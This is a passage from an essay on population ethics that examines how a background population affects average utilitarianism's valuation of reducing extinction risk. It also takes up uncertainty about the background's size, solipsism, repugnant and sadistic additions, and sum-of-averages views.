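$$\left(\frac{p\,|C|}{|C|+|Z|} + \frac{(1-p)\,|C|}{|C|+|Z|+|F|}\right)\delta w$$

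Setting the two equal gives an exchange rate, the most welfare per person that is worth giving up for each unit of risk:

$$\frac{\delta w}{\delta p} = \frac{|F|}{|C|} \cdot \frac{|Z|(\bar{F}-\bar{Z}) + |C|(\bar{F}-w)}{|Z|+|C|+p|F|}$$

On critical-level utilitarianism with the background average as the critical level, the limiting view in Theorem 1, the rate is

$$\frac{\delta w}{\delta p} = \frac{|F|}{|C|}(\bar{F}-\bar{Z})$$

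The formula for the average view simplifies when the three populations differ greatly in size. If the future is huge and the background is much smaller than the current generation, the rate is about $(\bar{F}-w)/p$. The size of the future has dropped out, as critics of the astronomical argument would expect. If the background is much larger than the current generation but much smaller than the future, the rate is about

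$$\frac{1}{p}\cdot\frac{|Z|}{|C|}(\bar{F}-\bar{Z})$$

This can be very large, but it grows with the background, not the future. The rate matches the critical-level view and rises in proportion to $|F|$ only when the background is much larger than the future.

Tarsney and Thomas give an example with $10^{10}$ people now at welfare 1, $10^{17}$ future people at welfare 2, a background average of 0 and an extinction risk of 0.5. The last column below converts their rates into the reduction in risk that would justify everyone alive giving up 0.02 units of welfare, or 2%.

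| View | Size of background | Exchange rate | Risk reduction worth 0.02 units each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0 | 2 | 1 in 100 |
| Average | $10^{13}$ | $4 \times 10^3$ | 1 in 200,000 |
| Average | $10^{20}$ | $2 \times 10^7$ | 1 in a billion |
| Critical level of 0 | Any | $2 \times 10^7$ | 1 in a billion |

The background of $10^{13}$ is the weighted count of past mammals, rounded down. The background of $10^{20}$ could represent either Earth's past vertebrates or a thousand alien civilisations, each as large as ours would become.

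With the $6.6 \times 10^{17}$ unweighted mammals as the background, the same formula gives a rate of about $1.9 \times 10^7$, within 7% of the critical-level figure. With only the $10^{11}$ humans of the past, and an average welfare of 1, the rate is about 22. So the result depends heavily on whether animals count, and for how much.

The risk of 0.5 matters as well, because of the $1/p$ in the formula. If humanity survives, the current generation will be such a small part of the total that its welfare will hardly affect the average. A sacrifice therefore noticeably lowers the average only if the catastrophe happens anyway. At a risk of 1%, the rate with no background is about 100 instead of 2.

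The same effect produces a strange result in the 2020 version, which compares certain extinction with certain survival. Suppose there is no background, and the current generation will have an average welfare of 1.5 if it is the last. Average utilitarians would accept a loss of up to five million units for each person alive to bring $10^{17}$ people at welfare 2 into existence. But if the current generation will be at welfare 1 when humanity survives, they would forgo a gain of at most about one unit each for the same future. So even without a background, average utilitarians could not always ignore the size of the future.

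### When survival counts as bad

All the rates in the table assume that the background average is 0. If the $10^{20}$ background lives instead have an average welfare of 3, and everything else stays the same, the rate becomes about $-10^7$. The future people would have good lives, twice as good as ours, but they would lower the average. An average utilitarian should then be willing to take 0.01 units from everyone alive to *raise* the risk of extinction by one in a billion.

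A larger background therefore makes survival matter more, but whether survival is good still depends on whether future people will be better off than the background population.

Judging by wild animals, the average welfare of the background population is close to zero. Most wild animals are small and die young, so their lifetime welfare has little time to become very high or very low. If the capacity for welfare depends on brain size, the average will be even closer to zero. Tarsney and Thomas think it may well be slightly negative, at least if welfare consists of pleasure and the absence of suffering, and they cite Yew-Kwang Ng and Oscar Horta on the suffering of wild animals. With a background average this close to zero, the average view would make much the same recommendations as totalism.

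If the background consists mainly of advanced aliens, nobody knows its average welfare. Their lives could be wonderful or terrible, and they could outweigh the animals even if they were rare. Suppose that a typical planet with life produces $10^{23}$ wild animals, and that one such planet in a million gives rise to a civilisation of $10^{35}$ individuals. The members of these civilisations would outnumber the animals by a million to one, so their welfare would almost entirely determine the average. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to use convergence to defend the importance of survival. Past animals make survival look good, but there are too few of them to match the largest possible futures. Aliens might be numerous enough, but we can't tell whether they would make our survival good or bad.

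### What longtermists gain

Rejecting additivity is no longer enough to dismiss the argument from the size of the future. If the background average is near zero and future lives are good, even the heavily discounted count of past mammals makes reducing the risk of extinction 2,000 times as important on the average view as it is with no background. The argument also applies to some variable value views. The simpler form of these views multiplies the average by a function of population size. It ranks survival as better whenever average utilitarianism does, provided the average in the world with survivors is not negative, because that world has both the higher average and the larger population.

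The average view still supports longtermism less strongly than totalism does. With the background of $10^{13}$, increasing the future from $10^{17}$ people to Bostrom's $10^{52}$ raises the exchange rate by less than a tenth of a percent, whereas raising future welfare from 2 to 4 doubles it. If humanity survived on Earth but never settled the stars, an average utilitarian with this background would regard that as a trivial loss, about one ten-thousandth as bad as extinction. With $5 \times 10^{20}$ past vertebrates, the larger future raises the exchange rate from $2 \times 10^7$ to $2 \times 10^{11}$, but under totalism it would be $2 \times 10^{42}$.

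We also can't tell from these rates whether we can reduce the risk. Even a rate of $2 \times 10^7$ is no reason to fund a project that does not change the probability of extinction.

MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, applies similar reasoning to bounded views, on which the value of the universe can never exceed some ceiling. In one essay in the series, he and Fin Moorhouse argue that such views need not make the size of our future less important. Each addition brings a smaller gain as the total approaches the ceiling, but they think our civilisation is probably a tiny part of a universe with many others. Anything we add would then move the total only a short way along the value curve, and any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch. The value we can add is therefore roughly proportional to the resources we use well. This argument depends more heavily on the existence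 of aliens than Tarsney and Thomas's does.

One could avoid the conclusion by putting the ceiling on the difference humanity makes, ignoring everyone else. As Moorhouse and MacAskill point out, such a view can prefer an option even when the alternative is at least as likely to bring the universe up to any level of value, and more likely to reach some levels.

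## Uncertain backgrounds and counterexamples

All these exchange rates assume that we know how large the background is. Tarsney and Thomas show that their results carry over to risky choices if a large enough background is certain to exist, and they leave uncertainty about the background for future work. But nobody is certain that fish are welfare subjects, or that there are alien civilisations.

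On average utilitarianism, giving someone $b$ units of welfare in a world of $N$ subjects raises the average by $b/N$. Suppose an agent is unsure of $N$ and assigns a credence $q_i$ to each possible size $N_i$. The expected value of the gain is then

$$b\sum_i \frac{q_i}{N_i}$$

On totalism, the gain is worth $b$ whatever the size of the world, but on the average view small worlds get far more weight than their probability alone would give them. Tarsney, in *Average Utilitarianism Implies Solipsistic Egoism*, imagines someone with 1% credence that the universe will only ever contain $10^{20}$ subjects and 99% credence that it will contain $10^{50}$. On the average view, the same improvement matters $10^{30}$ times as much in the smaller world, or about $10^{28}$ times as much after weighting by credence, so this person should act almost as if the larger world were impossible. Tarsney adds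 that if the larger world is real, people like us may be able to affect many more lives, which would make up some of the difference.

### The only subject in the world

Solipsism, the hypothesis that only oneself exists and everyone else is imaginary, describes the smallest world, with just one subject. Tarsney thinks it unreasonable to give this hypothesis a credence below $10^{-9}$. He argues that we should be at most 90% sure that our ordinary picture of reality is basically right, and that at least a tenth of the remainder should go to alternatives philosophers have already thought of. Those alternatives then share at least 1%, and solipsism is not millions of times less plausible than the others.

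Tarsney's example is Ava, an average utilitarian who can take one unit of welfare for herself or give a thousand other people a thousand units each. She thinks there are $10^{18}$ subjects if other people are real. The gift of a million units then has an expected value of about $10^{-12}$. The single unit for herself has an expected value of about $10^{-9}$, nearly all of it from the possibility that she is the only subject. Ava should therefore take the unit for herself. The gift would become the better choice only if she thought it about a thousand times less likely that she is the only subject.

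Variable value views are less vulnerable. Tarsney uses the form discussed earlier, where value is proportional to total welfare divided by $n + K$, and sets $K$ at a billion. A gain in a world of one then counts for about as much as a gain in a world of a million, because $K$ makes up nearly all of the denominator in both, so Ava should now make the gift. But if there are $10^{22}$ subjects, someone with the same credence in solipsism should still give their own interests 10,000 times the weight of anyone else's. A larger $K$ would reduce this weight, but it would also bring the view closer to totalism.

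Geometric rank-discounting does much worse than averaging. An agent alone in the world is the worst-off person and gets nearly full weight, but in a crowded world billions of people are worse off than almost anyone the agent could help. With $\beta$ at 0.99999, a unit of welfare for each of a million such people has an expected value below $10^{-4337}$.

### What a small doubt does to the value of survival

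Tarsney and Thomas do not calculate how uncertainty about the background affects their exchange rates, but their formula is easy to extend. In their example, $10^{10}$ people exist now at welfare 1, $10^{17}$ future people would have welfare 2, and the extinction risk is 0.5. Suppose the background population has a 1% chance of being $10^{13}$ and a 99% chance of being $10^{20}$, with an average welfare of 0 either way.

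| | Background of $10^{13}$ | Background of $10^{20}$ | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in the average from survival | 2.0 | 0.0020 | 0.022 |
| Loss in the average if everyone alive gives up one unit | $5.0 \times 10^{-4}$ | $1.0 \times 10^{-10}$ | $5.0 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| Exchange rate (gain divided by loss) | $4.0 \times 10^3$ | $2.0 \times 10^7$ | $4.4 \times 10^3$ |

The combined rate is only about 10% above the rate for the smaller background, even though the larger one is 99 times as likely. A sacrifice by the present generation lowers the average five million times as much in the smaller world, so nearly all of the expected reduction in the average comes from that world. The credence in the smaller background would have to fall to about one in five million for the combined rate to reach half of $2 \times 10^7$.

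This badly weakens the part of the argument that relies on past fish or distant aliens. Past mammals are a safer basis, but doubts about them also lower the rate. With 90% confidence in the background of $10^{13}$ and a 10% chance that only humans are welfare subjects, the rate falls from 4,000 to about 380.

The dominance of small worlds helps people who want to defend the importance of human survival. If the larger background consists of aliens with an average welfare of 3, human survival is bad when we consider that background alone. But with a 1% chance of the smaller background at welfare 0, the combined rate is about $3.8 \times 10^3$, and survival is good. Our ignorance about alien welfare may therefore matter less than it first seemed.

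### A gamble that is worse for everyone it affects

Uncertain numbers cause trouble even in a world of two people. Gustafsson and Spears (2023), in *Ex-Post Average Utilitarianism Can Be Worse for All Affected*, compare two prospects in which Ann has an even chance of existing:

| | If Ann exists | If Ann does not exist | Expected average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prospect A | Ann 1, Bob 1 | Bob 7 | 4 |
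| Prospect B | Ann 1, Bob 9 | Bob 1 | 3 |

The choice makes no difference to Ann. Bob has an even chance of 1 or 7 under A, and an even chance of 1 or 9 under B, so B is better for the only person affected. Yet A has the higher expected average, because Bob's good outcome under B comes when Ann exists, and her presence halves its effect on the average. This would be true even if B also raised Ann's welfare from 1 to 2. Gustafsson and Spears point out that variable value and rank-discounted views face the same kind of case, while totalism does not. Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber (2023) derive a utilitarian sum from weak principles of this sort in *Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance*.

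A background that is certain to exist resolves this conflict. If we add three people who exist either way, at any level of welfare, B has the higher expected average, because Ann's existence now changes the population from four to five instead of from one to two. If the size of the background is uncertain, similar conflicts can arise on a much larger scale.

### Changing the decision rule or the probabilities

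An average utilitarian could deal with solipsism by ignoring very small probabilities, but a 1% chance of a small background is too large to ignore. Ignoring very small probabilities would also mean rejecting some gambles on tiny chances of enormous value. Wilkinson's *Egyptology and Fanaticism* defends an argument for accepting such gambles that is analogous to the Egyptology objection. Someone who already accepts that the Egyptians matter may not be troubled by this argument.

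In a 2016 doctoral thesis, Thomas suggested instead dividing expected total welfare by expected population size. Solipsism then has almost no influence, because it contributes almost nothing to either figure. In the extinction example, this rule gives an exchange rate of about $2 \times 10^7$, the same as the critical-level view. The rate would still be $1.9 \times 10^7$ if the credences were reversed, with only 1% on the larger background. The choice between two ways of extending the same axiology to risk therefore changes the importance of survival by a factor of several thousand.

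Thomas's rule has a serious cost, which Tarsney illustrates with two equally likely states:

| | State 1 | State 2 | Expected total ÷ expected size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | 1 person at 10 | 9 people at 20 | 19 |
| Lottery 2 | 9 people at 11 | 1 person at 21 | 12 |

Lottery 2 has the higher average in both states, so an average utilitarian is certain to get a better outcome by choosing it. The rule nevertheless recommends lottery 1. It is hard to see how someone who believes the average is what matters could accept this.

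*Saving Average Utilitarianism from Tarsney*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, keeps expected averages but changes the probabilities. It relies on the self-indication assumption, under which we should reason as though we were randomly selected from all possible people. Suppose God tosses a fair coin and creates one civilisation on heads and 99 equally populous ones on tails. On this assumption, our existence is evidence for tails, and our credence in tails should be 99%. In general, we should multiply the probability of each world by the number of people in it. Since the average view divides the value of each gain by the same number, the multiplication and division cancel, and Ava should make the gift.

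Commenters on the post point out that the assumption has strange consequences of its own. If two physical theories fit the evidence equally well, but one implies a trillion times as many observers, we should be almost certain of that theory without doing an experiment. The assumption also pushes us towards believing in an infinite population, which has no ordinary average. And it helps only those who are very sure of it. If Ava thinks there is a 1% chance that the assumption is wrong, and that solipsism would then have its original probability of $10^{-9}$, selfishness still has ten times the expected value of the gift. The cancellation is also exact only if everyone who counts in the average is someone we might have been, and it is far from clear whether we might have been a fish.

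Carl Shulman noted in 2014 that the problem depends partly on decision theory. The results so far assume causal decision theory, which considers only what an agent's own act causes. On some other theories, we should choose as if we were deciding for every relevantly similar agent. In a huge universe full of civilisations that reason as we do, our choice might then shift the average noticeably, so large worlds would regain some of their weight. But those civilisations would no longer belong to the background, because what happens to them would depend on our decision. This reply therefore removes some of the background population that convergence needs, though past animals would stay in it.

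### Smaller stakes under moral uncertainty

Shulman also raised a problem for people who are unsure which moral theory is true. In the extinction example, survival raises the average by 1 unit without a background population, but by only 0.002 with a background of $10^{20}$. The background therefore makes survival far more important relative to an average utilitarian's other options, but 500 times less important in absolute terms. Someone who also gives some credence to a morality of keeping promises might conclude that the gain in the average is now too small to justify breaking a promise.

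Whether this follows depends on how we compare theories. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord have proposed treating moral theories like delegates in a parliament, with influence in proportion to their credibility. A delegate for the average view would then press for human survival, because nothing else in our world would raise the average as much. However, if the delegates could bargain before learning how large the world is, this delegate might trade influence in large worlds for more influence in small ones. Putting each theory on a scale from its worst possible outcome to its best would also weaken the average view, since the largest changes in the average are possible only in small worlds.

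### Repugnant and sadistic additions

Convergence also creates problems when everyone knows how large the background is. Average utilitarianism avoids the Repugnant Conclusion when we compare whole populations. Tarsney and Thomas show that it nevertheless implies two similar claims about adding people to a background:

- **Repugnant Addition:** for any population of excellent lives, there is some population of lives barely worth living, and some background, such that adding the barely good lives is better.
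- **Strong Sadistic Addition:** for any population of terrible lives, there is some population of lives worth living, and some background, such that adding the terrible lives is better.

For example, we can add either ten people at welfare 100 or 2,000 people at welfare 1. With no background, the averages are 100 and 1. With $N$ background lives at welfare 0, adding the larger group gives the higher average if

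$$\frac{2000}{N+2000} > \frac{1000}{N+10}$$

which is true when $N$ is above 1,980. Sadistic cases require a happier background. If the background lives are at welfare 5, adding ten people at −100 gives a higher average than adding a thousand people at 1 as soon as there are 343 background lives.

A standard additive view implies either the Repugnant Conclusion or its sadistic counterpart for whole populations, depending on its critical level, but not both. The average view implies both repugnant and sadistic additions, because its effective critical level changes with the background. Variable value views share this problem, as do the natural egalitarian views that subtract a penalty for inequality. Tarsney and Thomas find the additions nearly as counterintuitive as the original conclusions, but allow that others may not. A defender of averaging could reply that the Repugnant Conclusion is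 disturbing because it replaces a wonderful world with a mediocre one, whereas in the example the world is mediocre whichever group we add.

Spears and Budolfson (2021), in *Repugnant conclusions*, reject this kind of reply. They argue that the usual definition of the Repugnant Conclusion excludes cases with unaffected people for no good moral reason, and they prove that once these cases are included, every plausible way of ranking populations has some repugnant implication. In one of their examples, ten people already exist at welfare −10, and we can add either ten people at 9 or 10,000 people at one millionth of a unit. Totalism favours adding the ten, but averaging favours adding the 10,000 because they dilute the suffering of the existing people, and it would do so even if the added people's welfare were exactly 0. Spears and Budolfson conclude that escaping the Repugnant Conclusion "should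 not be a core goal" of population ethics, since it cannot help us choose between theories.

The same result gives people who adopted averaging mainly to avoid repugnance a reason to abandon it. They accepted the Egyptology objection in exchange for an advantage that averaging turns out not to have. Spears and Stefánsson, in *What calibrating variable-value population ethics suggests*, come close to this conclusion about variable value views. They require such a view to say, in at least some very weak cases, that adding good lives does not make the world worse. Given plausible figures for the size and welfare of the world's population over time, this requirement makes two leading variable value views nearly totalist. An earlier version of the study, *Calibrating variable-value population ethics*, concludes that wanting to avoid repugnance is not a good reason to choose these views.

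This can happen with the form that uses the constant $K$. Suppose $10^{11}$ people have an average welfare of 5. For adding someone at welfare 1 not to make things worse, $K$ must be at least $4 \times 10^{11}$. With $K$ at that level, a world of a trillion people at welfare 5 is better than a world of ten billion people at 100.

Risk creates another version of the problem. Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2023), in *Population ethics under risk*, show that maximising the expected average can favour a gamble that will almost certainly produce a vast population of barely good lives over a guaranteed excellent population. For example, a gamble with a 99.9% chance of an average welfare of 1 and a 0.1% chance of an average of 100,000 has an expected average of about 101, which is more than a guaranteed average of 100. Average utilitarians can avoid this by capping how good a life can be. Totalists and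 critical-level utilitarians face the same problem.

Theorists are still looking for a ranking that avoids these problems. *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (2025) proves that some ranking avoids both conclusions while satisfying the standard axioms, but also identifies a class of axioms under which no ranking can avoid both. Even a ranking that avoids repugnance among whole populations may still imply Repugnant Addition.

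### Steering average utilitarians from another galaxy

If outsiders affect what an average utilitarian should do, someone else can create outsiders to influence an average utilitarian's choices. Tarsney and Thomas imagine that everyone in the Milky Way is an average utilitarian and everyone in the Andromeda galaxy is a totalist. The galaxies can exchange messages but cannot otherwise interact. The Andromedans create an astronomical number of small, short-lived animals with welfare close to 0 and send us proof. Our background average is now near 0, so we start making the choices a totalist would make.

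A few billion such animals can change a single decision, as in the earlier three-option example. If average welfare was already positive, the new animals also lower it. By being average utilitarians, we would then have given the Andromedans a reason to make the universe worse by our own standards.

Nobody can manipulate a totalist in this way, because on a separable view the animals' existence is irrelevant to our choices. But Tarsney and Thomas do not think this is a strong reason to reject non-additive views, since nearly every agent, including totalists, can be exploited in some way. This seems right. The example gives average utilitarians a practical reason to worry about their neighbours, but it relies on the same dependence on outsiders as the Egyptology objection.

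### Averaging within birth cohorts

Grill's sum-of-averages view, which adds up the average welfare of each birth cohort, limits this dependence to people born at about the same time. It can make survival very important even without a background population of past animals. Suppose each cohort is one year's births, and only humans count. A billion years of births with an average welfare of 2 are worth $2 \times 10^9$. Raising everyone now alive by one unit improves about a hundred birth cohorts, so it is worth about 100. Survival is therefore worth $2 \times 10^7$ times as much, which matches the critical-level rate in the extinction example. But the value of survival on this view depends on how long humanity lasts, and increasing the number of people born each year adds nothing unless it raises the average.

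Grill assigns people to the year of their birth because counting them in every year they live would reward early death. For example, two people are born in the same year. The first lives to 80 with a lifetime welfare of 90. The second can either live to 80 with a welfare of 50 or die at 70 with a welfare of 48. If we add up the average lifetime welfare of those alive in each year, the early death raises the total by 130, because the second person no longer lowers the average in the last ten years.

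Counting people by birth avoids this, but distant contemporaries still matter. Tarsney and colleagues ask whether parents should delay having a child to avoid a year when huge numbers of cicadas hatch, so that the child affects the average more. The Andromedans could still influence us by creating animals in the right year. Even which births fall in the same year is unclear, because under special relativity, observers moving at different speeds can disagree about whether two distant births do.

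Their most damaging objection is the case described earlier, in which moving one person to a later cohort raises the sum of the averages although everyone is worse off. The person who moves is below average in the earlier cohort but above average in the later one, so both averages go up. Tarsney and colleagues argue that the view wrongly treats birth cohorts as having interests apart from those of their members. Averaging over everyone at once avoids the problem, and so does treating each person as a separate group, which is totalism. They think every view in between will be implausible.
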